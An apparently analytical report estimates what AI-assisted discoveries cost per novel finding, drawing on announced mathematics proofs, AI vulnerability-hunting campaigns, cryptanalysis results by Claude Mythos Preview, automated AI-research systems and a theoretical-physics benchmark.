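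As with the August results, a rival model soon repeated the result. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model. Anthropic's scaffold ran several isolated copies of the model, had one copy summarise their ideas, and passed the summary to further copies. The length of the final proof would be a poor indicator of the cost of such a process.

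In July, Alpöge announced the second breakthrough, a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Fortune (2026) reports that the determinant in Alpöge's example is −2 everywhere, but that the map sends three different points to the same place. No map can undo this, because it would have to send one point back to three.

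Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof language similar to Lean, within about a day. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. In September, Adamczewski and Bloom counted this result among those with unknown costs and unpublished prompts.

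### Navier–Stokes and the largest disclosed bill

OpenAI disclosed much more about its solution of a Millennium Prize Problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's agents proved that it can by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can speed up without bound in a finite time.

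OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives token counts for failures as well as for the success. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they tried, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's API prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. These figures are only proxies, because the company used a stronger, unreleased model. But they fit the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

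Including the other problems makes the cost of the Navier–Stokes result only 2.3 times as high, whereas in Epoch AI's attempts with GPT-6 Astra, the total cost was about 48 times that of the successful runs. The difference is largely because people at OpenAI cut the unsuccessful attempts short. OpenAI started groups of agents on every open Millennium Prize Problem and a few others. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. If the Euler result counts as a second finding, the 300 billion tokens cost about $7.5 million per finding.

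Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had stated a cost of about $200 per result, or $400 at Astra's prices. The cost of an announced result rose more than 10,000-fold, even as the models improved, because OpenAI had picked a much harder problem and was willing to spend far more on it. The increase is therefore not evidence that mathematical discovery was becoming unaffordable.

The project began with a rumour on September 1 that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had worked on related questions for almost a year, with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, not Navier–Stokes, so an inaccurate rumour was enough to prompt millions of dollars of spending on computing. Willison compares this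 to software security, where news that a flaw exists can be enough for others to find it.

Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had got the direction it followed from their work, and whether their Codex sessions had played a part. OpenAI denies having looked at their work or their user data, and points out that the proofs differ significantly. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If it did, Tao's complaint about overlap would extend to unpublished work, which outsiders cannot check, and the work of two mathematicians would be part of the cost of the discovery.

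### How far people guided the models

The four announcements from May to September disclosed very different things:

| Result | Spending | Unsuccessful work | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Not stated | Collection of unstated size | Mathematicians checked and rewrote the proof |
| Jacobian (July) | Unknown | Unknown | Mathew prompted the question |
| Ten Astra results (August) | About $2,000 in tokens | Other major problems, number not stated | People prepared the manuscripts |
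| Navier–Stokes (September) | "Millions of dollars" | Most of 170 billion tokens on other problems | People redirected agents and passed on ideas |

Human guidance is the hardest of these to convert into dollars, because a short hint can save a lot of computing. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. They later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* fairly describes the 10,000 agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The token count covers the agents' work but not the human guidance.

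In August, Anthropic reported a new result about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The staff member in charge gave Claude very little guidance, mostly sending messages such as "keep going". These messages probably still affected the cost, because they seem to have helped Claude get over its initial doubt that it could make progress. Claude then downloaded 54 papers to check that the finding was new, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work.

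Claude's original task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude failed. OpenAI's September project must have included the hypothesis too, since it covered every open Millennium Prize Problem, but OpenAI's announcement reported no solution to it. A full account of what AI companies spent on the Riemann hypothesis would therefore have to add up the costs of unsuccessful work at both companies.

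Even brief guidance may depend on expertise. Alpöge was responsible for the Jacobian counterexample, the Fable rerun and, with Buckmaster, the forced Euler result. Expert judgment about what to ask and when to persist may have contributed to all three, and someone with less of it might have got much less from the same model and budget.

People can also contribute after the model has finished. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model's original unit distance proof gave no value for δ, and Sawin supplied the 0.014. The nine mathematicians produced a shorter, human-checked version of the argument. A token bill for the model's proof would leave out the cost of these improvements.

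OpenAI credits its system with the mathematical arguments in the ten August results, but its staff helped with the Lean proofs and the manuscripts. Less is known about what people did before the search began. Alpöge saw little in the announcement about how OpenAI had prompted the model, and Marcus thinks a person probably came up with the idea for the search.

The choice of problems matters even more for OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The average cost per proof would be a fair estimate of the cost per novel finding only if it included the cost of failed attempts and the proofs were reasonably distinct from one another.

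### A publicity figure or a market price

Sceptics can treat the announced prices as lower bounds chosen for publicity. Tao warns of "non-scientific incentives", and Marcus thinks that OpenAI, under heavy financial and competitive pressure, needed a win. The sceptics have a good case for the August results, because the $2,000 excludes the cost of the manuscripts, the Lean proofs and probably the failed attempts. Nobody could plan a research programme on the assumption that major results cost $200 each.

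Companies seeking publicity don't always report low costs, however. OpenAI volunteered that the Navier–Stokes result had taken enormous computing power, and it published a token count that included the failures. These announcements share a bias in which results they cover, and it can make findings look either more or less expensive than they are.

The stated prices may also indicate what a capable user can now buy. The Fable rerun is the best evidence for this, since it needed only a public model and a generic prompt. Tao cites a controlled test that supports the same reading, the second round of First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but never posted online. At least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade from expert referees on seven of the problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. A few hundred dollars is a realistic price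 for answering a well-posed question within a model's ability.

A mathematician who cares about one particular conjecture may spend $300 and get nothing, while someone who is happy to solve any open problem can spread the money over many attempts and expect to pay the all-attempts cost. Cheap proofs are therefore much more useful to the second kind of customer, such as an AI company looking for results to announce.

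In March 2025, Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 of computing each. Mowshowitz reports that Litt conceded in August 2026, although no such paper existed yet, because it was "just a matter of time". The Astra results would have met the price limit even at $20,000 each, while the Navier–Stokes result, at $6.5 million, would have cost 65 times the limit. Besiroglu's announcement didn't specify whether the $100,000 had to cover failed attempts, which could change whether a result met the limit.

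## Software vulnerabilities and cryptanalysis

Software security has better cost records than announced mathematical results, because several campaigns have published their total spending as well as the price of a single run. Findings are also often easy to check. For example, a researcher can run an input that supposedly crashes a program and see whether it does. Counting findings is harder, because software flaws range from trivial to catastrophic and separate searches often turn up the same ones. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers and digital signatures, has far fewer findings, and only one company seems to have published what any of them cost.

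### A whole campaign and one good run

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About 1,000 runs together cost under $20,000. The run that found the most critical flaw, a 27-year-old bug, cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that number "only makes sense with full hindsight".

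The same campaign produced several dozen lesser findings. If there were about 40, the all-attempts cost was at most $500 each. But the cost rises to as much as $20,000 for a single finding if only flaws as serious as the worst one count. That is about 400 times the cost of the successful run, even though the model, prices and runs are the same.

A second search covered FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have tested heavily for years. Several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws. The maintainers had fixed three of them by version 8.1, or about $3,300 per fixed flaw. That figure is an upper bound because many more flaws were still going through private disclosure. Anthropic doesn't consider one of the flaws critical, even though it had escaped every human reviewer and automated test for 16 years.

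Almost all the flaws came from runs with no human input after the opening prompt. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check reports before sending them to maintainers, and the $20,000 and $10,000 figures exclude their fees.

The gap between the cost of one run and the cost of a whole campaign is even wider for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a research programme connected with Anthropic, had GPT-5 scan 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The scan cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per run, and found two new flaws, or $1,738 per flaw. If the two successful runs cost about the average, the cost per flaw across all attempts was more than 1,400 times the cost of a successful run.

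Even the $1,738 figure excludes a second scan, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws in the same contracts at higher API prices. Together the two scans must have cost over $6,950, or more than $3,476 per flaw. The second scan was useful for comparing models but found no additional flaws.

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall sharply. They report that the median number of tokens in a successful attempt fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models, and conclude that the same computing budget now buys about 3.4 times as many successes. These figures apply to contracts already known to be vulnerable. In the scan of 2,849 contracts, a 70% saving on the two successful runs would have cut the bill by less than $2. The cost per flaw would fall by close to 70% only if the failed runs also got shorter or the model succeeded on contracts where it now fails.

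Choosing targets better would also lower the cost per finding. Simple filters had already reduced 9.4 million contracts to the 2,849 by requiring, among other things, public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 in available funds. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker could screen out more of the contracts that aren't worth scanning.

### Planted flaws and the $152 task

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, has the most detailed public accounts of any AI security project. In its August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams searched 53 pieces of adapted open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task and compares it with bug bounties, the rewards organisations pay outsiders for reporting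 flaws.

This comparison is misleading because a flaw and a task are different units. Carney writes in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* that a team could succeed at a task by proving a flaw existed, patching it, correctly judging a bug report, or grouping related results. Each of seven teams could therefore have several successes from one flaw.

The $152 may not even include all the computing. Carney puts total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists the points each team earned, and each kind of success was worth a known range of points, so the totals imply roughly 400 to 700 successes. Total spending would then be more than $500 per success, and spending on language models alone about $120 to $210. The $152 therefore probably leaves out the cloud machines, which made up over three-quarters of the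 total, though it may instead count repeated proofs of the same flaw as separate successes. One system produced over 1,200 proofs for a single planted flaw before it crashed.

Most of the flaws weren't novel, because the organisers had planted nearly all of the 63 on which they scored the teams. The teams found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about, of which DARPA counted 18 and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. If only these count as findings, the all-attempts cost per finding is about $20,000 on DARPA's count and $14,400 on the later one, or around 100 times the advertised $152. Both figures overstate the cost of searching for real flaws alone, because the money also paid for finding planted flaws and writing patches.

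Planting flaws lets the organisers know what the systems missed. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for OpenBSD, because nobody knows how many flaws it still has. But the detection rate for planted flaws depends on how hard they are to find. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of varied inputs, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. The AI systems found 22 that fuzzing missed. The cost per planted flaw is therefore partly the cost of fuzzing, which predates these models.

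Engineering faults also affected the price per finding. The systems that finished second and third both stopped working long before the end, so their yield is weak evidence of what their models could have found in the remaining time.

Dividing each campaign's spending by its findings gives these prices:

| Campaign | Computing bill | Findings counted | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | About 40, all severities | Up to $500 |
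| OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | The most critical flaw | Up to $20,000 |
| FFmpeg | About $10,000 | 3 fixed flaws | About $3,300 |
| Smart contracts, GPT-5 only | $3,476 | 2 new flaws | $1,738 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $359,000 | 25 real flaws | About $14,400 |

The table can't show whether finding flaws got cheaper between 2025 and 2026. Its highest and lowest prices both come from the OpenBSD campaign, and the AI Cyber Challenge paid for a lot besides discovery.

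### Severity

A count of serious flaws depends on how accurately their severity is rated. By April 2026, expert contractors had reviewed 198 reports from Mythos Preview and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. Later reviews were less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers a much larger effort in which Anthropic and about 50 partners used the model on important software. Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate findings by late May, and the model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

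The two samples may have contained different mixes of flaws, so the drop from 89% to 62.4% doesn't prove that the model got worse at rating them. But at the lower rate, someone who divided the spending by the number of flaws the model rated high or critical would have to raise the result by 60% to get the cost per confirmed high or critical flaw.

AI-assisted findings may also be less severe than others. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a collection of discovery counts from many fields, covers 36 flaws disclosed in the data-transfer tool curl in roughly the first half of 2026. Of the 15 that show some sign of AI involvement, 12 are rated low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The sample is small, and for 14 of the 15 the only sign is that the finder works for an AI security company. Still, a cost per curl flaw that ignored severity would make AI look better than it should.

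The measure can also hide progress. Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software and grades the worst crash on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and ten at the highest. It produced a bit more than twice as many total crashes per run as the older models, but its improvement at the highest level can't be expressed as a ratio because the older models had no crashes there.

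For smart contracts, severity can be measured more directly, as the money an attacker could take. Xiao and colleagues also tested models on flaws that attackers had exploited, and simulated how much each could yield. Between them, the models could exploit 19 flaws that attackers had used after the models' training data ended, and two of these accounted for 92% of the total value of the 19. A flaw's value also changes over time. One of the two new flaws from the scan could have yielded about $2,500 when GPT-5 found it, but nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money.

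### Duplicates

Two systems that find the same flaw have made only one discovery, but it can be hard to decide whether two flaws are the same. Five of the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were the same mistake at different points in one long function. The organisers counted five, while several teams' filters counted fewer. Some systems recognised the pattern and repaired all five together. Counting the five as one would raise the cost per flaw without changing how safe the software is.

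Confirmation rates can include duplicates. Anthropic defines its true positive rate as the share of reviewed findings that the reviewing firms confirm as real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. Some of the valid reports in Project Glasswing may therefore not be novel findings.

It is hard to tell how many findings are duplicates. VulnCheck (2026), a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger in July and found only two of its 2,736 entries marked as duplicates. Another 245, or 9%, had been withdrawn. Reviewers may remove most duplicates before they reach the ledger, in which case the money spent finding them would still belong in the all-attempts cost.

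Outsiders can also find a flaw at about the same time as an AI system. During the AI Cyber Challenge, maintainers independently found and patched one of the real flaws that the teams reported. Four days after the smart-contract agents found one of their two flaws, an attacker exploited it and took about $1,000. The patched flaw and the exploited one were both new when the AI systems started looking, but the public would soon have learned of them without AI.

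### Code that nobody has examined

When a capable model first searches an old program, it can find flaws that have built up over decades. A repeat search by the same model has fewer left to find, so each one should cost more. The OpenBSD figure is the cost of a first search. The cost per flaw of keeping the software safe afterwards depends on how many flaws programmers add with new code, and it could be much higher or much lower.

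A better model can find many more flaws in software that an earlier model has already searched. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's spending on each search isn't public, so part of the increase may be due to a larger search.

How well others have already examined the code matters too. OpenBSD and FFmpeg are good tests of ability because experts had examined both closely. The smart contracts were all less than about six months old, and the scanning team couldn't find a way to contact the developer of one of them. GPT-5 found two new flaws in these contracts at $1,738 each, which may be due as much to a lack of earlier scrutiny as to the model's ability.

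Cryptography has the same problem. According to *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), the best human analysts have spent decades on a few leading standards and left many other ciphers under-analysed. Like the neglected Erdős problems, these ciphers would probably yield cheap findings.

### Donated credits

Project Glasswing is the largest AI security campaign with published counts, but Anthropic has not disclosed its total spending. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws. If the partners had used all of it in the first month and paid for nothing else, each flaw would have cost an average of less than $10,000. They presumably used much less, so the true figure could be anywhere below that.

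Free credits can leave spending unreported. A partner that uses them to search its own code has no bill to report, and Anthropic reports the value of the credits it offered but not how much was used. The partners' staff time is also unreported.

The AI Cyber Challenge shows that sponsors can track costs better. Each team received $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in language-model credits for the final, and Zhang and colleagues report how much the teams used. Five of the seven used less than a quarter of their model credits, while the winner used 59% of its model credits and 87% of its cloud budget. The $359,000 computing bill for the final excludes the cost of the two years it took to build the systems. The top three teams won $8.5 million in prizes, nearly 24 times that bill.

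Hidden spending also makes it hard to explain why the number of reported flaws has grown. *How much has discovery accelerated?* suggests that people may simply be spending far more on the search. If spending and the number of reported flaws had both tripled, the cost per flaw would be unchanged, and the rise would not be evidence of greater efficiency.

The counts are hard to check because Anthropic withholds details of a flaw until maintainers have fixed it, and most of these flaws are still unfixed. Withholding details is standard practice and protects users, but Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that the company was asking outsiders to trust it. The review by outside firms answers part of this objection, but it doesn't provide the total cost, which Anthropic could have published without endangering anyone.

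### Two prices in cryptanalysis

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented two new results by Mythos Preview, each costing roughly $100,000 at API prices. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme under review as a possible US standard. The other improves the best attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affects any system in use.

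These seem to be the only published prices for AI-assisted cryptanalysis. According to Anthropic, language models a year earlier couldn't break even the most basic ciphers, so there is no earlier cost per finding for comparison. Two round figures from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

The $100,000 is closer to the cost of a successful project than to the cost of all attempts. It does cover many ideas that failed during the AES work, which alone took a billion output tokens. But Anthropic hasn't said how many other schemes it had tried before these two, or what that cost. It later widened the search and found further weaknesses in reduced versions of two ciphers, LEA and Serpent, and small improvements on three other algorithms, without giving costs for any of these.

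People did little work during the search and much more afterwards. The HAWK result took about 60 hours. A researcher who didn't specialize in that branch of cryptography gave occasional advice, mostly about project management. On AES, the model's first answer was that there was nothing to find. The researcher told it to look for something worth publishing and, over the next three days, sent three short messages to keep it from switching to easier goals. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, the money already spent would have gone to another unreported failure.

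Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking the AES result. Checking it and writing the paper took several hundred hours, partly because they had to learn the subject first. An experienced cryptanalyst might have needed less time, but would also have charged for the work. The $100,000 figure doesn't include any of this labor.

The HAWK result was easier to check because anyone can create a key, run the attack from start to finish and see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can do that for the AES result, so people had to verify the argument itself. The full cost of a finding in cryptanalysis therefore depends heavily on whether the resulting attack is practical.

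### Finding a weakness and running an attack

The cost of discovering a weakness is separate from the cost of using it. In the best-known recent example, human researchers in 2022 broke SIKE, another candidate in the US search for new standards, with an attack that took only about an hour on a laptop. The electricity for that hour costs pennies. The total cost of the discovery, which nobody has published, includes the researchers' time and training, and arguably the unsuccessful efforts of other experts who had examined the scheme.

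AI results show the same separation:

| Weakness | Cost of discovery | Cost of running the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SIKE (2022, by people) | Not published | About an hour on a laptop |
| HAWK-256, the smallest version | About $100,000 | Under four hours on a large server |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | Not published | Under an hour on a desktop computer |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | About $100,000 | Far beyond any computer |

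SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the HAWK attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, or about 355 core-hours. Renting that server time would probably cost less than $50, so discovering the attack cost at least 2,000 times as much as running it once. The discovery cost is paid only once, like the cost of designing a drug, and each later use of the attack costs only the computing.

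The relation is reversed for AES. The attack requires the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages per second. The $100,000 paid for knowledge about the cipher's safety margin, which is useful to designers but doesn't help anyone steal data.

Cheaper discovery would let researchers, or criminals, examine more schemes, whereas cheaper attacks would let more people use a weakness that somebody has already found. Dollars per novel finding measures only the cost of discovery, so a report that quotes laptop time as the price of a break is giving the cost of the attack instead.

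### Why a theoretical improvement is a different unit

Anthropic's two results cost the same, and a simple count would score them equally. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, calls them "very different in quality". For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of an attack fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, so an attack that had been unrealistic could be run in an afternoon. For reduced AES, the attack became 200 to 800 times faster but remained impossible to carry out.

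Teams can also easily split a theoretical improvement into several findings. A team could publish a threefold speed-up, then another, and count two findings where a more patient team would count one ninefold improvement. Anthropic's further work includes gains of less than a factor of ten on the Salsa20 cipher and the Poseidon and SHA-1 hash functions. Its July total is seven with these gains, four without them, and three if the AES result is also excluded. The total is zero if only practical breaks of systems in use are counted, which is the standard that matters most to the public.

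An impractical attack can be a more important result than a practical one, and it can end a candidate scheme's chances. The attack on LEA runs on a desktop, but only against a version with 13 of the full cipher's 24 rounds. The AES attack can't be run at all, but it may be better evidence of research ability because experts have studied that cipher for a quarter of a century. The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of the scheme's appeal.

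Separate counts and costs for theoretical improvements, practical attacks on reduced or proposed schemes, and practical attacks on systems in use would be more informative. Attacks on systems in use should also be counted separately from ordinary software flaws, which a programmer can usually fix in one product. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) points out that breaking a cryptographic building block undermines every system that uses it and can expose data that people protected with it years ago.

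*CryptanalysisBench*, a collection of cryptographic schemes for testing AI models, may eventually supply better cost data. Academics built it in partnership with Anthropic. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, quotes its creators reporting attacks that, as far as they know, were new. Researchers could total the cost of failures as well as successes, as with Epoch AI's Erdős problems.

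### Important results without a price

The most consequential AI findings in cryptography so far have no published cost. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. But they are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of plan.

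Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and haven't said how many weaknesses they found or how much they spent. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) distinguishes these weaknesses from another recent Anthropic result, a theoretical method that could one day help break encryption, and gives no cost for either.

This secrecy is reasonable because even a price could help an attacker, by showing how much computing a similar search might need. A rumour set off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, which shows that information can matter even when it isn't technical.

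The more dangerous a finding is, the less likely companies are to publish what it cost, so the public cost data is skewed toward less dangerous findings. Companies can safely publish the cost of weakening a candidate scheme or a reduced cipher because nobody depends on either. If AI systems become able to break widely used cryptography cheaply, the public ratio for cryptanalysis might not change, because companies would withhold the results that would lower it.

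## Laboratory science, theoretical physics and AI research

Most of science has no cheap, decisive test like a proof checker, which can reject a faulty proof for almost nothing, or a crash, which shows that a software flaw is real. Experts may need weeks to judge a claim about how neurons age or about a better way to train a model, and they may still disagree. Spending in these fields is often easy to add up, but the number of findings depends on who judges them and how strictly.

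### Fifteen dollars a paper

The Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system that comes up with an idea in machine learning, writes and runs code to test it, and writes up the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) puts the cost at about $15 per paper, mostly API fees. This was the first widely quoted price in this area.

An independent test found an even lower cost. The main experiments in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) cost $42 and produced seven manuscripts, or $6 each, although five of the 12 ideas failed. People, mainly an undergraduate, also worked about 25 hours, or 3.5 hours per manuscript. Even at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that labour would cost about $25 per manuscript, four times as much as the computing.

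A paper may contain no novel finding, because its experiment may not have tested the idea or its result may already be known. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) lists common faults in the system's papers, including naive ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, and inaccurate citations. The system searches the literature for similar work, but a language model then decides whether the idea is new.

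Yamada and colleagues also tested a later version on human reviewers by submitting three of its papers to a 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones, and they scored one of the three above the acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have produced about two acceptances. The team had also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, and acknowledges that the total cost would have been higher without this filtering. Because only one of the three papers passed, the cost per accepted paper was at least three times the cost per paper, even before counting the discarded work. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

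The team also built an automated reviewer, which agrees with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do but makes different mistakes. Among papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, it accepted about 52% of those the conference had rejected. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, human reviewers accepted only 17% of rejected papers. A developer who relied on this automated reviewer would count many failures as successes and so underestimate the cost per finding.

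Human review has a different weakness when papers are this cheap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can submit many generated papers and disclose only the acceptances. At $15 each, 20 papers cost $300. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. With enough submissions, a few weak papers would probably get in by luck.

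Improving a paper can cost more than writing it. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports spending about $65 per paper on five rounds of AI reviews, new experiments and rewriting. A second AI reviewer scored some of the revised papers lower than the originals. Even where the score rose, the finding itself may not have improved.

### From candidates to findings

In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) came much closer to measuring a cost per finding, because they tracked failures and checked the results in several ways. Their system designed experiments on AI agents in virtual environments and attempted each of 50 ideas five times. It flagged 19 ideas as having interesting results. Outside researchers then reviewed the reports, and the team inspected the code and tried to replicate the results. Six discoveries passed these checks as at least minimally sound and incrementally new.

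| Unit counted | Number | Computing cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 250 | $4.23 |
| Candidate finding | 19 | $56 |
| Finding that survived the checks | 6 | $176 |

The code inspection mattered because the system's papers could differ greatly from what its code had done, and a reviewer who saw only the paper would have missed the difference.

A specialist also helped before the experiments began, choosing the 50 ideas from a pool of about 2,000 and writing two or three sentences of advice on each. Jansen and colleagues found that without this advice, the number of acceptable discoveries would fall by about a third, which would raise the cost of each to roughly $260. The advice therefore saved about $90 of computing per finding. The six successes from 50 ideas are close to the one in ten that *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* gives, but in both cases the standard for success was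 modest.

Edison Scientific's Kosmos searches for discoveries in the natural sciences by repeatedly analysing data and reading papers. According to the paper *Kosmos*, an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. They reproduced 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirmed 82.1% of those based on the literature. But only 57.9% of the statements that combined the two were accurate, and discoveries often depend on that kind of interpretation.

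At these error rates, an accurate statement costs 26% more than the average statement, and an accurate interpretation costs 73% more than the average interpretation, regardless of the cost of a run. The 73% figure is rough, because the percentages imply that the scientists assessed only about 19 interpretations.

The number of discoveries is also debatable. Of the four results that count as new, two add evidence for discoveries others had already made, one is a new method of analysis, and only one, a mechanism in the ageing of neurons, is a clinically relevant discovery that no human researcher had made before. Counting that one alone would make the cost per finding seven times as high as counting all seven results. An expert in the field corroborated each result with an independent analysis, but repeating the original experiment might still reveal problems. Because the seven results are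 highlights, the all-attempts cost would also need to include any less successful runs.

It is unclear whether longer runs are better value. The academic groups that worked with Kosmos judged that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the length of the run, up to 20 cycles. If so, the cost per finding stays level, whereas in the trial on conjectures from the encyclopedia of number sequences, each extra dollar bought fewer proofs. But the Kosmos groups also estimated how long the work would have taken them, and by that measure the amount of research only about doubled when the number of cycles quadrupled from 5 to 20.

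*Kosmos* describes Google's AI co-scientist as a system that generates hypotheses through repeated reasoning but doesn't perform or analyse experiments. Its computing bill could therefore give only a cost per candidate finding, excluding the cost of the laboratory work that could verify it.

### Physics problems with an answer key

The cheapest results outside pure mathematics come from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for hard problems whose answers were unpublished, easy to verify and almost impossible to guess. Some contributors used unpublished calculations from their notes. More often, contributors changed a detail of a problem they had solved in a recent paper.

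One problem asks for the Page time, roughly when a black hole starts to give back information about what fell into it, in a four-dimensional model. A published paper had already worked it out for a five-dimensional model, and one of that paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents, other experts would have taken several days.

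Five agents attempted the 50 problems with web search and the ability to run code, but without hints. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right for $116.28:

| Model | Correct answers | Total cost at API prices | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116.28 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240.43 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95.01 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37.42 | $1.39 |
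| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $311.71 | $14.84 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the lowest cost per correct answer, but it got almost half the problems wrong. Ranking models this way makes sense only for someone who already has the answers. A physicist without them would have to check all 50 results to find the correct ones. If each check cost more than about $1.20, as any physicist's time would, GPT-6 Astra would be the cheaper choice.

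Prices also depend on how the model is paid for. Chandra and colleagues paid $180 for a GLM 5.3 subscription, which covered this test and a second one without web search. The same work would have cost $683 at API prices.

GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it. No other model solved that problem either. The team at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. The model's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case. Each agent attempted the full set only once, so a repeat could give slightly different scores.

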